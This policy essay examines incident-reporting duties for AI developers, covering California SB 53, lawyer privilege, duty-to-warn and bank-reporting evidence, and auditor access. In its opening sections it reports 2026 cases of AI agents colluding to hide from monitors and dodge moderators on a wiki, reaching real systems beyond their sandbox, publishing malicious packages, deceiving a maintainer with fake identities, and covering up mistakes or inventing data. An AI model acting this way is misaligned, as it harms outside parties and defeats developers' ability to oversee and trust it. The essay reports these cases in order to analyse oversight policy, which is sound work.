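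OpenAI may have detected its agents' activity on a German wiki late, but still well before the public did. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses looked at the wiki. The researchers infer that employees had found the activity and shut it down. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that they had known for weeks. This evidence does not quite support TNW's conclusion that no monitoring system caught the activity. If OpenAI did detect it before the public, its monitoring gave the company some warning without alerting outsiders.

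Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its past evaluation runs after OpenAI's July announcement. It has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models that had been told they had no internet access reached real systems during hacking exercises. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. With that many records, a developer can easily hold an unfavourable safety fact without knowing it. SB 53's deadline starts on discovery, so it would not have started for these incidents if Anthropic had never looked.

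| | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who brought it to light | Did a reporting duty clearly apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face breach** | July 2026 | By 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | California: no. EU: arguable |
| **German wiki** | About two months, including May | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | Outside researchers and Reuters | California: no. EU: arguable, though OpenAI did file a report |
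| **Claude's hacking exercises** | Before Anthropic's review | During the review, after 21 July | Anthropic | California: no. EU: arguable |

An independent laboratory discovered that AI agents had probed public data providers while doing ordinary data retrieval tasks. As early as March, agents turned to probing when normal retrieval failed. Some of the services that agents probed in 2026 belonged to governments.

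More cases may exist. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes volunteers who searched elsewhere for the phrases and odd names that agents had used on the wiki. They found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of these finds are only a few posts, many have not been independently confirmed, and for most of the new sites nobody has shown which company ran the agents. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki case.

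### OpenAI's explanation, and the report to Brussels

OpenAI described the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that the agents had not followed human intentions, and said it resembled cases the company had already disclosed. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. It did not say when it had learned of this one. Employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them.

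The argument about standards has some force, because OpenAI had no rule for deciding what to publish, and a company that publishes every odd thing its agents do will look worse than one that publishes nothing. But the missing standard does not explain why OpenAI refused to answer a direct question. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan, it would not tell them.

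The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki. This is the best evidence so far that a legal duty can make a developer disclose something it would not volunteer, but it is weak. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have filed it after Reuters published the story. OpenAI may also have filed out of caution, since it is not obvious which of the Code's categories covers thousands of edits to a dormant website. The public learned nothing from the report until journalists asked about it.

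### Why California's definition misses these events

Nobody died in any of these incidents, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so they could meet only the part of the definition about a model deceiving its developer. Arnold and Llerena think the agents in the Hugging Face breach may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to complete its test by illegitimate means. But simply using every available route to finish a task is not necessarily deception, and the public did not know whether these agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably does not apply.

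The breach would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet. Greater hacking ability raises the risk of a disaster, but so do most improvements in AI. An intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths. Arnold and Llerena conclude that it is unclear whether the state definition covers the breach, and that the definition will certainly not cover every similar event.

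Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the wiki came to light. The wiki seems the stronger case of deception, because the agents advised each other on hiding from human monitors and set up a backup page when moderators began deleting their posts. The test the agents were taking does not seem to have been designed to make them collude. But it would be hard to show that cheating on a test materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover these events.

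Claude's hacking exercises affected strangers' machines, but they fit the definition less well than the wiki does, because nothing in the public account suggests that Claude set out to deceive Anthropic.

In another case, from July, the UK AI Security Institute tested agents that it had deliberately given internet access. Agents created fake identities to persuade a volunteer maintainer of open-source software to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. This was plainly both deception and a near miss. However, the state definition covers only deception of the AI's developer, and the agents tried to deceive someone else.

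More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition requires a developer to know too much before it reports. It often takes an investigation to establish whether an agent practised deception or whether an event shows increased risk. A developer that has not investigated can truthfully say it does not know whether the conditions are met, and so file no report.

### How much wider the trigger should be

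Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, but would not limit the duty to those events. They would base it on whether information is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, indicates advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. A regulator with the power to make detailed rules could remove a type of event from the list once it was well understood. The regulator would also need investigative powers, because nobody can specify in advance every question that an incident will raise.

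The best reason for a narrow trigger is that agents often do things their developers did not intend. METR found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest evaluation tasks. In the UK institute's tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests would have about 800 runs to write up. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report that a developer submits, so a large number of minor reports would leave reviewers less time to notice the serious ones. Reporting would also burden developers, since the engineers who can explain an incident are usually the ones trying to contain it.

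A wider definition may also be hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, notes that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control. It compares the problem with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A list based on deaths and dollar losses is cruder, but companies can apply it.

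Reporting could also expose trade secrets. A useful report on an escape by an unreleased model would reveal what the model can do, how the developer tests it, and perhaps a weakness that other attackers could exploit. SB 53 keeps reports from the public, which seems better than leaving the events unreported, but this works only if the developer trusts the state's security. SB 53 also does not clearly bar the state from using a report against the developer that filed it, so requiring reports of more kinds of incidents would increase developers' legal risk.

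A broad reporting duty may also fail to become law. TechNet, a trade group, led industry opposition to a separate California bill about AI in critical infrastructure. A California Assembly analysis found that the opponents' main concern seemed to disappear once legislators removed the bill's incident-reporting system. SB 53 was a compromise after the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a tougher bill in 2024.

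Arnold and Llerena propose to address the volume problem by requiring less detailed reports where the trigger is broad and more detailed ones where it is narrow. The existing state form takes little effort, so it can cover many events, and the state can reserve more onerous disclosures for narrow categories. Most incidents could go into a periodic report, and a developer in a crisis could send a brief notice and follow it up later. This would reduce the work for developers, but state officials would still have to read every report, and the proposal does not settle what "unexpected" means.

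A reporting trigger based on which systems an agent used might be easier to apply than one based on deception or surprise. For example, a rule could require developers to report whenever a model acts on an outside computer system that its task did not authorise it to use. Engineers could usually check that in the logs without deciding what the agent was trying to do. The rule would probably cover Hugging Face, the German wiki, Claude's hacking exercises and Aldermoor, but not cheating that stays inside the test. The existing clause on deception would still be needed for a model that deceived its developer without touching anything outside.

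### Changes since September

OpenAI responded to the wiki story by promising a framework for disclosing misalignment found in training, evaluation and deployment. On 16 September it published six reports of incidents it called concerning, as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* recounts. In some, agents covered up mistakes or presented invented data as fact. State law would probably not have required any of these reports, so voluntary disclosure can reveal incidents that legal reporting duties miss. But OpenAI decides which incidents to publish and when, and its rivals need not publish any.

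Two days later Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the AI safety laws. Among other things, they had to consider whether the definition of a critical safety incident should cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order could not change the definition itself. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that Newsom had suggested a special legislative session, which could be based on the recommendations.

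The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. If California adopts both the wider reporting and the shutdown power, developers will have to report more events and will have more to lose by reporting them. Under SB 53, a report might already expose a large developer to a fine of up to $1 million, for instance by showing that it had not followed its own safety framework. With the new power, the state might also shut a model down in an emergency because of what a report contained, which could harm the developer far more than a fine.

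Federal law could still override the state duties. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. The draft, which he criticises, would have barred states from requiring AI companies to report incidents, publish safety plans or undergo independent evaluation. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state powers. By Wiblin's account, the concessions seemed to cover standards for evaluators and the existence of shutdown switches, but not incident reports.

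SB 53 already contains a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would not also have to report to California, but failing to meet the federal standard would violate SB 53.

### How many reports the duties have produced

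Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of the incident reports it has received under these duties. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state web page with the portal where developers and the public file reports, gives no figures. The governor's November announcement refers to dozens of recent escapes from test environments, but this is a count of events rather than reports. The only filing an authority has publicly confirmed is OpenAI's report to the Commission about the wiki.

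From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not require the report to cover the summaries of internal risk, so the public may never learn how many the state received or whether they mentioned any of the models involved in the 2026 incidents. If the report shows no incidents for 2026, readers will not be able to tell whether developers withheld qualifying events or the definition excluded everything that happened.

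## When an intermediary must report, do people tell it less?

SB 53 and similar state laws put the reporting duty on the developer. Lawmakers could instead put a duty on an intermediary, someone who learns facts because others disclose them, such as the developer's lawyer. A lawyer would usually lose less than the developer by reporting. But a lawyer knows only what clients disclose, and clients may disclose less to a lawyer who must report it. Aldermoor's manager might not have asked counsel about the agent's escape if asking would have led to a report.

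Scholars have argued over this effect for about two centuries. Measurements are much scarcer, and the best-known ones come from psychotherapy and banking.

### Why clients can confide in lawyers

US law protects conversations between lawyers and clients in two ways. Attorney-client privilege prevents a court from forcing either of them to reveal what they told each other in order to get or give legal advice. Professional confidentiality rules go further and, with some exceptions, stop the lawyer from volunteering the client's information to anyone.

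The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. Accountants had found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, had made payments to government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad, and the company later told the authorities about some of the payments. The tax authority then demanded the completed questionnaires. The Court held that the privilege covered them, including answers from employees too junior to decide what the company would do, because these employees often have the facts a lawyer needs. But the privilege covered only what employees had told the lawyers, so the tax authority could still question them about the payments. Under this rule, a regulator with the power to question Aldermoor's engineers could ask what the agent did, but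 not what they told counsel about it.

In *A Positive Theory of the Attorney-Client Privilege and the Work Product Doctrine*, Allen, Grady and colleagues (1990) explain how such secrecy might help courts as well as clients. They accept that it has a drawback, because the privilege gives clients a reason to be more candid only if it makes unfavourable facts harder for opponents to find. They cite a survey in which lawyers who mostly handled large cases said that in about 30% of those they had taken to judgment, they still held arguably significant information that another party had never discovered.

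The benefit comes from what Allen and colleagues call contingent claims, legal arguments that depend on admitting something unfavourable. Suppose a careless driver hits a pedestrian who stepped into the road without looking. A driver who knows no law may think the only defence is to deny having been careless. A lawyer who hears the truth can offer an honest defence, that the pedestrian was careless too. On this theory, secrecy reduces lying in court because it makes the driver more willing to tell the lawyer the truth. Similarly, an engineer at Aldermoor might assume that any escape is illegal and deny that one happened. A lawyer who knew the facts might advise the company to admit the escape and show that it had ended the run quickly.

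US law also protects material that lawyers prepare for expected litigation. Allen and colleagues argue that lawyers often cannot look for helpful facts without also finding harmful ones. If opponents could demand everything a lawyer found, lawyers would investigate less. A developer has the same reason to avoid a safety test if it must report the result.

Their theory is about litigation, and they set aside advice given outside it, where the aim is to get clients to obey the law. The theory therefore supports protecting a developer's defence against a lawsuit more strongly than it supports keeping quiet about a hazard that still exists.

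### The reply that outsiders lose nothing

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham attacked lawyer-client privilege in 1827. Its defenders said that clients could not safely instruct a lawyer who might have to testify against them. "Not with safety? So much the better," he answered, arguing that the criminal law exists to deny offenders any hope of safety. He thought innocent clients would benefit if courts could question their lawyers, since the lawyers would have no guilt to reveal.

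Bentham's argument also applies to reporting duties. If a client will disclose a fact only to someone who keeps it secret, the regulator will not learn it whether or not lawyers must report. A duty that silences this client therefore deprives the regulator of no information, and the regulator learns whatever other clients still tell their lawyers.

Kaplow and Shavell reached a similar conclusion in *Legal Advice About Information to Present in Litigation* (1989). As Allen and colleagues summarise their model, a lawyer who knows all the facts helps the client choose which ones to present. The court then sees more favourable facts and fewer unfavourable ones, so people who break the law can expect lighter penalties. Lighter penalties are useful only if the original ones were too high, in which case lawmakers would do better to reduce them.

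Allen and colleagues object that this reasoning would also justify denying lawyers to the guilty altogether, and nobody knows who is guilty before the trial. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had answered Bentham similarly, arguing that many people are partly in the right but would avoid a lawyer because they are also partly in the wrong, or mistakenly think they are. This seems a good objection for AI incidents. SB 53 leaves "loss of control" undefined, so an engineer may need a lawyer's help to work out whether anything reportable has happened.

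Bentham's argument also leaves out the possibility that a lawyer who hears about a hazard in confidence will persuade the client to remove it before it harms anyone.

### Whether secrecy produces candour

Simon (2017), in *Attorney-Client Confidentiality*, doubts both that secrecy makes clients more candid and that their candour does much good. He compares the present rules with a more moderate rule, under which lawyers would keep secrets unless disclosure was clearly necessary to prevent substantial injustice. The present rules can produce strange results, as in an Arizona case where the court held that a lawyer could not reveal information that might free a wrongly convicted prisoner, although the client was dead and disclosure could not hurt him.

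Clients will reveal facts they know will help them without a promise of secrecy, and Simon thinks a lawyer can explain in general terms which kinds of fact would help. Clients are more reluctant to reveal damaging facts, but secrecy protects those facts less than they may suppose. An opponent in a civil case can demand most relevant facts, and many businesses must disclose facts to tax, environmental and other regulators. A lawyer responsible for a client's compliance with such a duty must insist on disclosure, even of something learned in confidence. A developer's counsel who hears about a critical safety incident therefore cannot honestly promise that the state will never find out.

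Supporters of secrecy hope that lawyers will talk clients out of unlawful plans. Simon points out that clients who mean to obey the law can describe their plans without any promise of secrecy. The promise matters to those who might go ahead anyway, and they may find breaking the law more attractive if the lawyer tells them that the penalty is lower than they feared. Learning about SB 53's modest fines could have this effect on a large developer.

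Simon also sees signs that the legal profession does not fully believe its own argument. If confidential advice prevented a great deal of harm, secrecy should be strongest for the worst harms. But the only exception for harm to others that all US jurisdictions share is for death and serious injury. Most states also require therapists to report child abuse, although therapists' training should make them better than lawyers at talking people out of harmful behaviour.

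His best evidence is a survey of 145 lawyers in Tompkins County, New York. Of the 63 who replied, 72% said they told clients in general terms that everything was confidential, without mentioning the exceptions. If clients speak freely because they misunderstand the protection, a moderate change in the rules might not affect them much. However, the survey was small, covered one county, and recorded what lawyers said they told clients, not whether clients told them more as a result.

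Simon writes that there is virtually no information about the overall effects of secrecy and that the legal profession has never shown interest in finding out, so he does not show that secrecy has no effect. His proposal is also milder than a reporting duty, since lawyers would still keep most secrets and disclose only in clear cases. A client might accept that risk but say nothing to a lawyer who had to report every incident.

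### An invented example

Suppose the staff of several developers know 100 unfavourable safety facts between them. If lawyers have no duty to report, staff tell them 80 of the facts, and 10% of those eventually reach the regulator because the lawyers persuade their clients to come forward. If lawyers must report, staff tell them only 30, but the lawyers pass on 90% of those. Suppose also that developers repair half of the problems lawyers hear about in confidence, and all of those they hear about under the duty, since the regulator will probably ask about them.

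| | No duty on lawyers | Duty on lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts that staff tell lawyers** | 80 | 30 |
| **Facts that reach the regulator** | 8 | 27 |
| **Problems that developers repair** | 40 | 30 |

The duty more than triples what the regulator learns, even though staff tell lawyers less than half as much as before. But it also leaves ten more problems unrepaired. Reduced candour is therefore not enough to show which rule is better.

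The duty's effect depends on how much staff still tell lawyers. If they still told lawyers more than 40 facts, the duty would improve both reporting and repair. If they told fewer than nine, it would make both worse. Between those figures, the regulator would learn more but developers would repair less.

A lawmaker then has to decide how much good a report does compared with a repair. In the table, the duty leads to 19 more reports and ten fewer repairs, so it is worth having if a report does a little more than half as much good as a repair. A report could easily do more good than one private repair if it leads the regulator to warn every other developer about the same weakness, but it does no good if nobody reads it.

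The example treats all facts as equally serious. In practice, staff would probably be most reluctant to mention the worst ones, so the 27 facts that reached the regulator might be mostly minor.

It also assumes that problems get repaired because someone tells a lawyer. Engineers can often fix a sandbox without consulting the legal department. If they would make the same repairs whether or not counsel knew, a reporting duty on lawyers would prevent very few of them. It would prevent more where a repair needs a lawyer's backing, for instance when an engineer wants to delay a release and the managers refuse.

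### Lawyers who work for companies

The strongest arguments for lawyers' secrecy concern individuals, and Simon considers the case weaker for organisations. In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies, Congress had to decide what company lawyers should do with evidence of wrongdoing. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to set rules for lawyers who practise before it.

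Under the SEC's rule, a lawyer who finds evidence of a material violation must tell the company's chief legal officer or chief executive. If they do not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the board or a committee of independent directors. The SEC also proposed that an outside lawyer should, in some circumstances, resign and notify the SEC if the board failed to act, a step known as noisy withdrawal. Lawyers' groups objected that executives would stop confiding in them, and the SEC never adopted the proposal. The final rule permits, but does not require, a lawyer to inform the SEC without the client's consent in certain cases, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury.

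Reporting to the board is easy to reconcile with confidentiality because the lawyer's client is the company, not the executive who may have broken the law, so the information stays with the client. Reporting to the SEC exposes the company, so the company as a whole has a reason to withhold information from the lawyer.

An outside reporting duty would probably change the behaviour of an engineer at Aldermoor less than that of the executives who decide whether to involve counsel. An engineer who talks to counsel already risks having the conversation passed on, because the privilege in *Upjohn* belongs to the company, which can give it up and hand an employee's statements to the government. Company lawyers routinely warn employees of this before an interview.

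Lawyers can also prevent harm without reporting anything. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines people who can stop misconduct by refusing to take part. A lawyer, for example, may decline to sign an opinion that a company needs to sell shares. Kraakman thought it made sense to hold these gatekeepers liable when four conditions were met: ordinary penalties failed to deter the wrongdoer, gatekeepers lacked enough reason of their own to refuse, they could reliably stop the misconduct whatever other options the wrongdoer had, and the law could get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

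A lawyer can refuse to sign without revealing any secrets, so this approach should discourage candour less than a reporting duty. But it works only if the client needs the signature. Aldermoor can run an agent in a sandbox without a legal opinion, so its counsel has no signature to withhold. The approach would suit an auditor better if the law required the auditor's approval before a release. Even then, a client that knew the auditor might refuse would have some reason to hide damaging facts.

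### What happened when therapists had to warn

The best-known attempt to measure the effect involves therapists. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him detained, but a supervisor had him released. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her. Her family sued, and in 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Most states later adopted some version of the rule, though some only permit therapists to break confidentiality and don't require them to act.

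Critics predicted that patients would stop talking about violence or stop coming to therapy. Edwards collected surveys of therapists. In one, 25% said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a later one, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a reason to exaggerate because they disliked the added liability.

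Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, looked at homicides instead. He found that mandatory duties to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, the doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, sets out the method in detail. He used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and estimated an equation that is, in simplified form,

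log of homicide rate = *a* × mandatory duty + *b* × permission to warn + state + year + other factors

The term for each state accounts for permanent differences between states, and the term for each year accounts for changes that affected the whole country. Edwards also let each state have its own trend, and controlled for unemployment, police spending, drug use and other possible causes of violence. The coefficient *a* measures how far homicides differed from the level expected in a state once it had a mandatory duty.

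Several checks support the conclusion that the laws caused the increase in homicides. Homicides did not shift in the two years before a law took effect, which suggests that states were not simply reacting to rising violence. Laws made by judges and by legislatures had similar estimated effects. The increase was larger for killings by someone the victim knew, at about 10% to 13%. That fits the theory, because the duty usually applies only when the therapist can identify the intended victim. Edwards also tested for effects on car theft, larceny, robbery and manslaughter, which the laws should not affect, and reports only about as many significant results as chance would produce. Readers cannot confirm the main manslaughter check from the thesis, because the table repeats nearly all the homicide figures, apparently by mistake.

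The estimates are imprecise. The increase is about 6% if Edwards counts a law from the year it passed (95% range roughly zero to 12%), and just under 5% if he counts from the first full year (about 1% to 9%). Permission to warn had no clear effect, but its range runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 11%, so the data cannot show that permission is safer than a duty.

One result, however, is hard to explain if patients say less when they expect to be reported. The thesis estimates that killings by people known to the victim fell by about 16% in four states where courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty if the right case came up.

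The size of the main effect is also a little surprising. Edwards cites a British estimate that people who had recently been in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the US share were similar and this group committed all the extra homicides, it would have had to commit about 50% more than before to raise the total by 5%. Edwards suggests that the affected group is larger, because it includes people the laws kept out of treatment.

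Econometricians have since found that this kind of method can distort the average effect when states adopt laws at different times and the effects grow or fade, because early adopters become part of the comparison group for later ones. The effects Edwards measured may have grown over time, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Most importantly for reporting duties, the study did not measure what patients told their therapists. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts or avoided treatment, but therapists may also have turned away risky patients or avoided asking about violence. Confidentiality rules would not solve the problems on the therapists' side if therapists remained liable for patients they had failed to assess.

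Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9% more suicides among teenagers in states with duty-to-warn laws, but no effect among adults. This is weaker support than an independent study would be, because the same researcher was studying the same laws. The lack of an effect among adults also makes it less likely that the laws damaged mental health care generally.

Therapists' legal risk seems to have been smaller than they feared. Soulier, Maislen and Beck (2010), in *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, found 70 cases on the duty between 1985 and 2006, mostly appeals. Plaintiffs won six, defendants won 47, and courts sent the other 17 back for further proceedings. The psychiatrist Alan Stone warned in 1976 that the duty could be disastrous for psychotherapy, but conceded in 1984 that it had done less damage than he and others had feared.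 Even if courts rarely enforced the duty, patients may have reacted to it, because they would have known only what their therapists told them about it.

When therapists in states with mandatory-warning laws won in court, it was most often because the patient had never told them of a threat against a specific victim. This gives therapists a legal reason not to ask about threats. If a law required a developer's lawyer to report only what the lawyer had been told, it would create the same incentive, and a careful lawyer might begin a meeting by explaining which facts not to mention.

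Even if Edwards's estimate is right, it does not apply directly to AI companies. A patient who stops talking loses treatment that might have prevented the violence, whereas a developer whose staff stop talking to counsel still has engineers who understand the problem. The therapy evidence makes it more plausible that a reporting duty can do harm by silencing people, but it is little help in estimating how much Aldermoor's staff would withhold.

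### Reports that bury the important ones

A reporting duty can also fail because the intermediary reports too much. Banks in the United States must report transactions they find suspicious so that the authorities can look for money laundering. A bank may be fined heavily for missing a case but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Such reports wrongly identified the former presidential candidate Bob Dole, among others.

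Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that first decides whether to pay for monitoring, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether a transaction is criminal. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not how suspicious it was, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

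Suppose that 100 of a bank's 1,000 transactions are money laundering. Monitoring flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 innocent ones, so half of the 180 flagged transactions are criminal. Ten of the 820 unflagged transactions are also criminal. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $100 and that the government uncovers one in ten of the crimes the bank fails to report.

If a bank doesn't report a flagged transaction, its expected fine is 0.5 × 0.1 × the fine, which exceeds the $100 cost of a report once the fine is above $2,000. For an unflagged transaction, the expected fine is (10 ÷ 820) × 0.1 × the fine, which exceeds $100 once the fine is above $82,000. A bank that monitors therefore reports only the flagged transactions if the fine is between those amounts, and all 1,000 if it is higher. When it reports all of them, the government knows only that one report in ten concerns a crime,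 which it could have worked out without any reports.

Monitoring also costs money, so the fine has to be high enough to make the bank monitor transactions. If monitoring is expensive and reporting is cheap, any fine that high also makes the bank report everything, so no fine gives the right result. In this example, that happens when checking a transaction costs more than $720.

Takáts proposes lower fines, or a period without fines for banks with good reporting records. He also suggests charging a fee for each report, because every additional report makes the others less informative. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole so that they did not become a tax. His model also has the surprising result that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. The government will already be investigating harder, so a bank is more likely to be caught for failing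 to report, and it may start reporting everything if the fine stays the same.

US figures from the period fit the theory. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The number of suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. In 2005, the US agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing defensively, whether or not a transaction was suspicious. This complaint is stronger evidence than the fall in prosecutions, because investigators may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and a report can help the police without leading to a money-laundering charge.

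Researchers have tested the theory more carefully in Italy, with mixed results. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in the number of reports banks filed after official inspections with the change at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So more pressure on an intermediary can produce more useful information, at least when the pressure comes from inspections.

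dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, studied Italy between 2009 and 2012, after new rules had asked banks to use more of their own judgment. They concluded that false alarms probably increased and that banks probably missed fewer real cases. They inferred the fall in missed cases from a theoretical model, because nobody can directly count crimes that banks overlook. The two Italian studies are compatible, since one examined inspections and the other a change in the rules. dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also cite research that found less over-reporting and better information in the Netherlands after a similar change, so the problem is not inevitable.

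A duty on lawyers could make clients less candid and also produce more reports than the regulator can read, which could reverse the result of the example with 100 safety facts. Suppose the 27 facts that lawyers pass on under a duty arrive among 500 reports, most of them trivial, and the regulator has time to read only 100, chosen at random. It would find about five of the 27. With no duty, it might receive only ten reports, read them all and learn eight facts.

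Needless reports seem unlikely while AI developers face only small fines. But a lawyer who faced a personal fine or the loss of a licence would have little reason to hold back a doubtful case if the form took ten minutes. Short forms have advantages, but they remove one of the few deterrents to needless reports.

The regulator could ask lawyers to grade each report by seriousness, whereas Takáts's model assumes that a bank cannot say how suspicious it is. But if the law punished lawyers only for grading incidents too low, they would soon mark everything as serious. The regulator would have to check a sample of the grades and object to exaggeration as well as understatement.

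## Auditors and evaluators: what they may say and what they must say

Lawyers mostly learn what their clients choose to mention, but auditors can ask for the records and evaluators can run the model and see what it does. An auditor should therefore lose less information than a lawyer would under a duty to report, because a developer cannot keep a log from someone with a legal right to read it just by saying less. However, none of the main AI laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 requires auditors or evaluators to report a danger directly to government, so what they may say depends largely on their contracts.

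### Facts an outsider can take and facts it must be told

Aldermoor's log records when its agent reached the stranger's web server. An auditor with a right of inspection can demand that log whether or not Aldermoor likes the result. Inspection would not reveal an engineer's suspicion that the server had been misconfigured for months, or a conversation in which a manager decided not to check. Someone has to volunteer those facts, and a reporting duty gives them a reason to withhold them.

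The two sorts of fact are hard to separate because auditors rely on staff to tell them where to look. Anthropic had to search 141,006 evaluation runs for its own incidents, and no auditor could read that many closely. Suppose a developer has 100 unfavourable safety facts, 60 in its records and 40 only in people's heads. With helpful staff, the auditor finds 45 in the records and hears 25 more. If the auditor must report everything, staff stop helping, and it finds 30 in the records and hears five. That leaves it with 35 facts instead of 70, and 15 of the 35 lost facts were in records it was entitled to open. The regulator may still be better off, since it receives 35 facts and might otherwise have received none.

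A developer can also keep facts out of the records by not writing them down or by having its lawyers run the investigation. Illinois's SB 315 entitles auditors to the materials they reasonably need, but does not specify whether that includes material covered by attorney-client privilege.

Evaluators produce many of their facts themselves, so if an outside team finds that a model will help with a cyberattack, the developer cannot withhold the result. But it can decline to invite the team back, or offer less time and a more heavily safeguarded version of the model. A reporting duty on evaluators seems more likely to reduce invitations than to reduce candour. Inspection rights do not help evaluators if developers are not required to give them access.

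### The terms on which outsiders get in

An evaluator who tests an unreleased model usually signs a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer may ask to see the write-up before publication. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, which METR said was not true of its other published reports. METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation, so OpenAI had a reason to check the draft for secrets. But when a company has power of approval, readers cannot tell whether it removed confidential information or embarrassing findings.

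METR says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Commercial auditors need fees, usually from the company they audit. The Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, allows the developer to pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

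The Act does not limit the developer's choice of auditor in the following year, so an auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client without anyone breaking the rule on payment. The only protection is that the developer must still hire an auditor, whereas it can drop a voluntary evaluator it dislikes without finding a replacement.

SB 315 also lets the developer forbid copying, restrict note-taking, impose confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These precautions make sense for model weights or instructions for defeating safeguards. They could also leave the auditor with little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding, and the Act does not say who decides whether a restriction is excessive.

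California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires an audit report to state which matters the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in its access or evidence. A developer can still refuse to hand over a log, but the auditor should then disclose the refusal in the report. The law also bars auditors from reviewing their own work and individuals from seeking a job with a developer while they are auditing it.

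### What the texts require auditors to disclose

| | Who receives the findings | What the public sees | Must the auditor report a danger to government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | The developer, which sends the state a redacted copy | A summary and the redacted report | No |
| **California AB 1405** | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | No |
| **California SB 813** | The client; the state hears only about the auditor's methods and independence | Whatever the client chooses to publish | No |
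| **EU Code of Practice** | The developer, which passes available reports to the European AI Office | Some summaries, and what evaluators of released models publish | No |
| **White House Accord** | A committee of the developer's board | Nothing specified | No |

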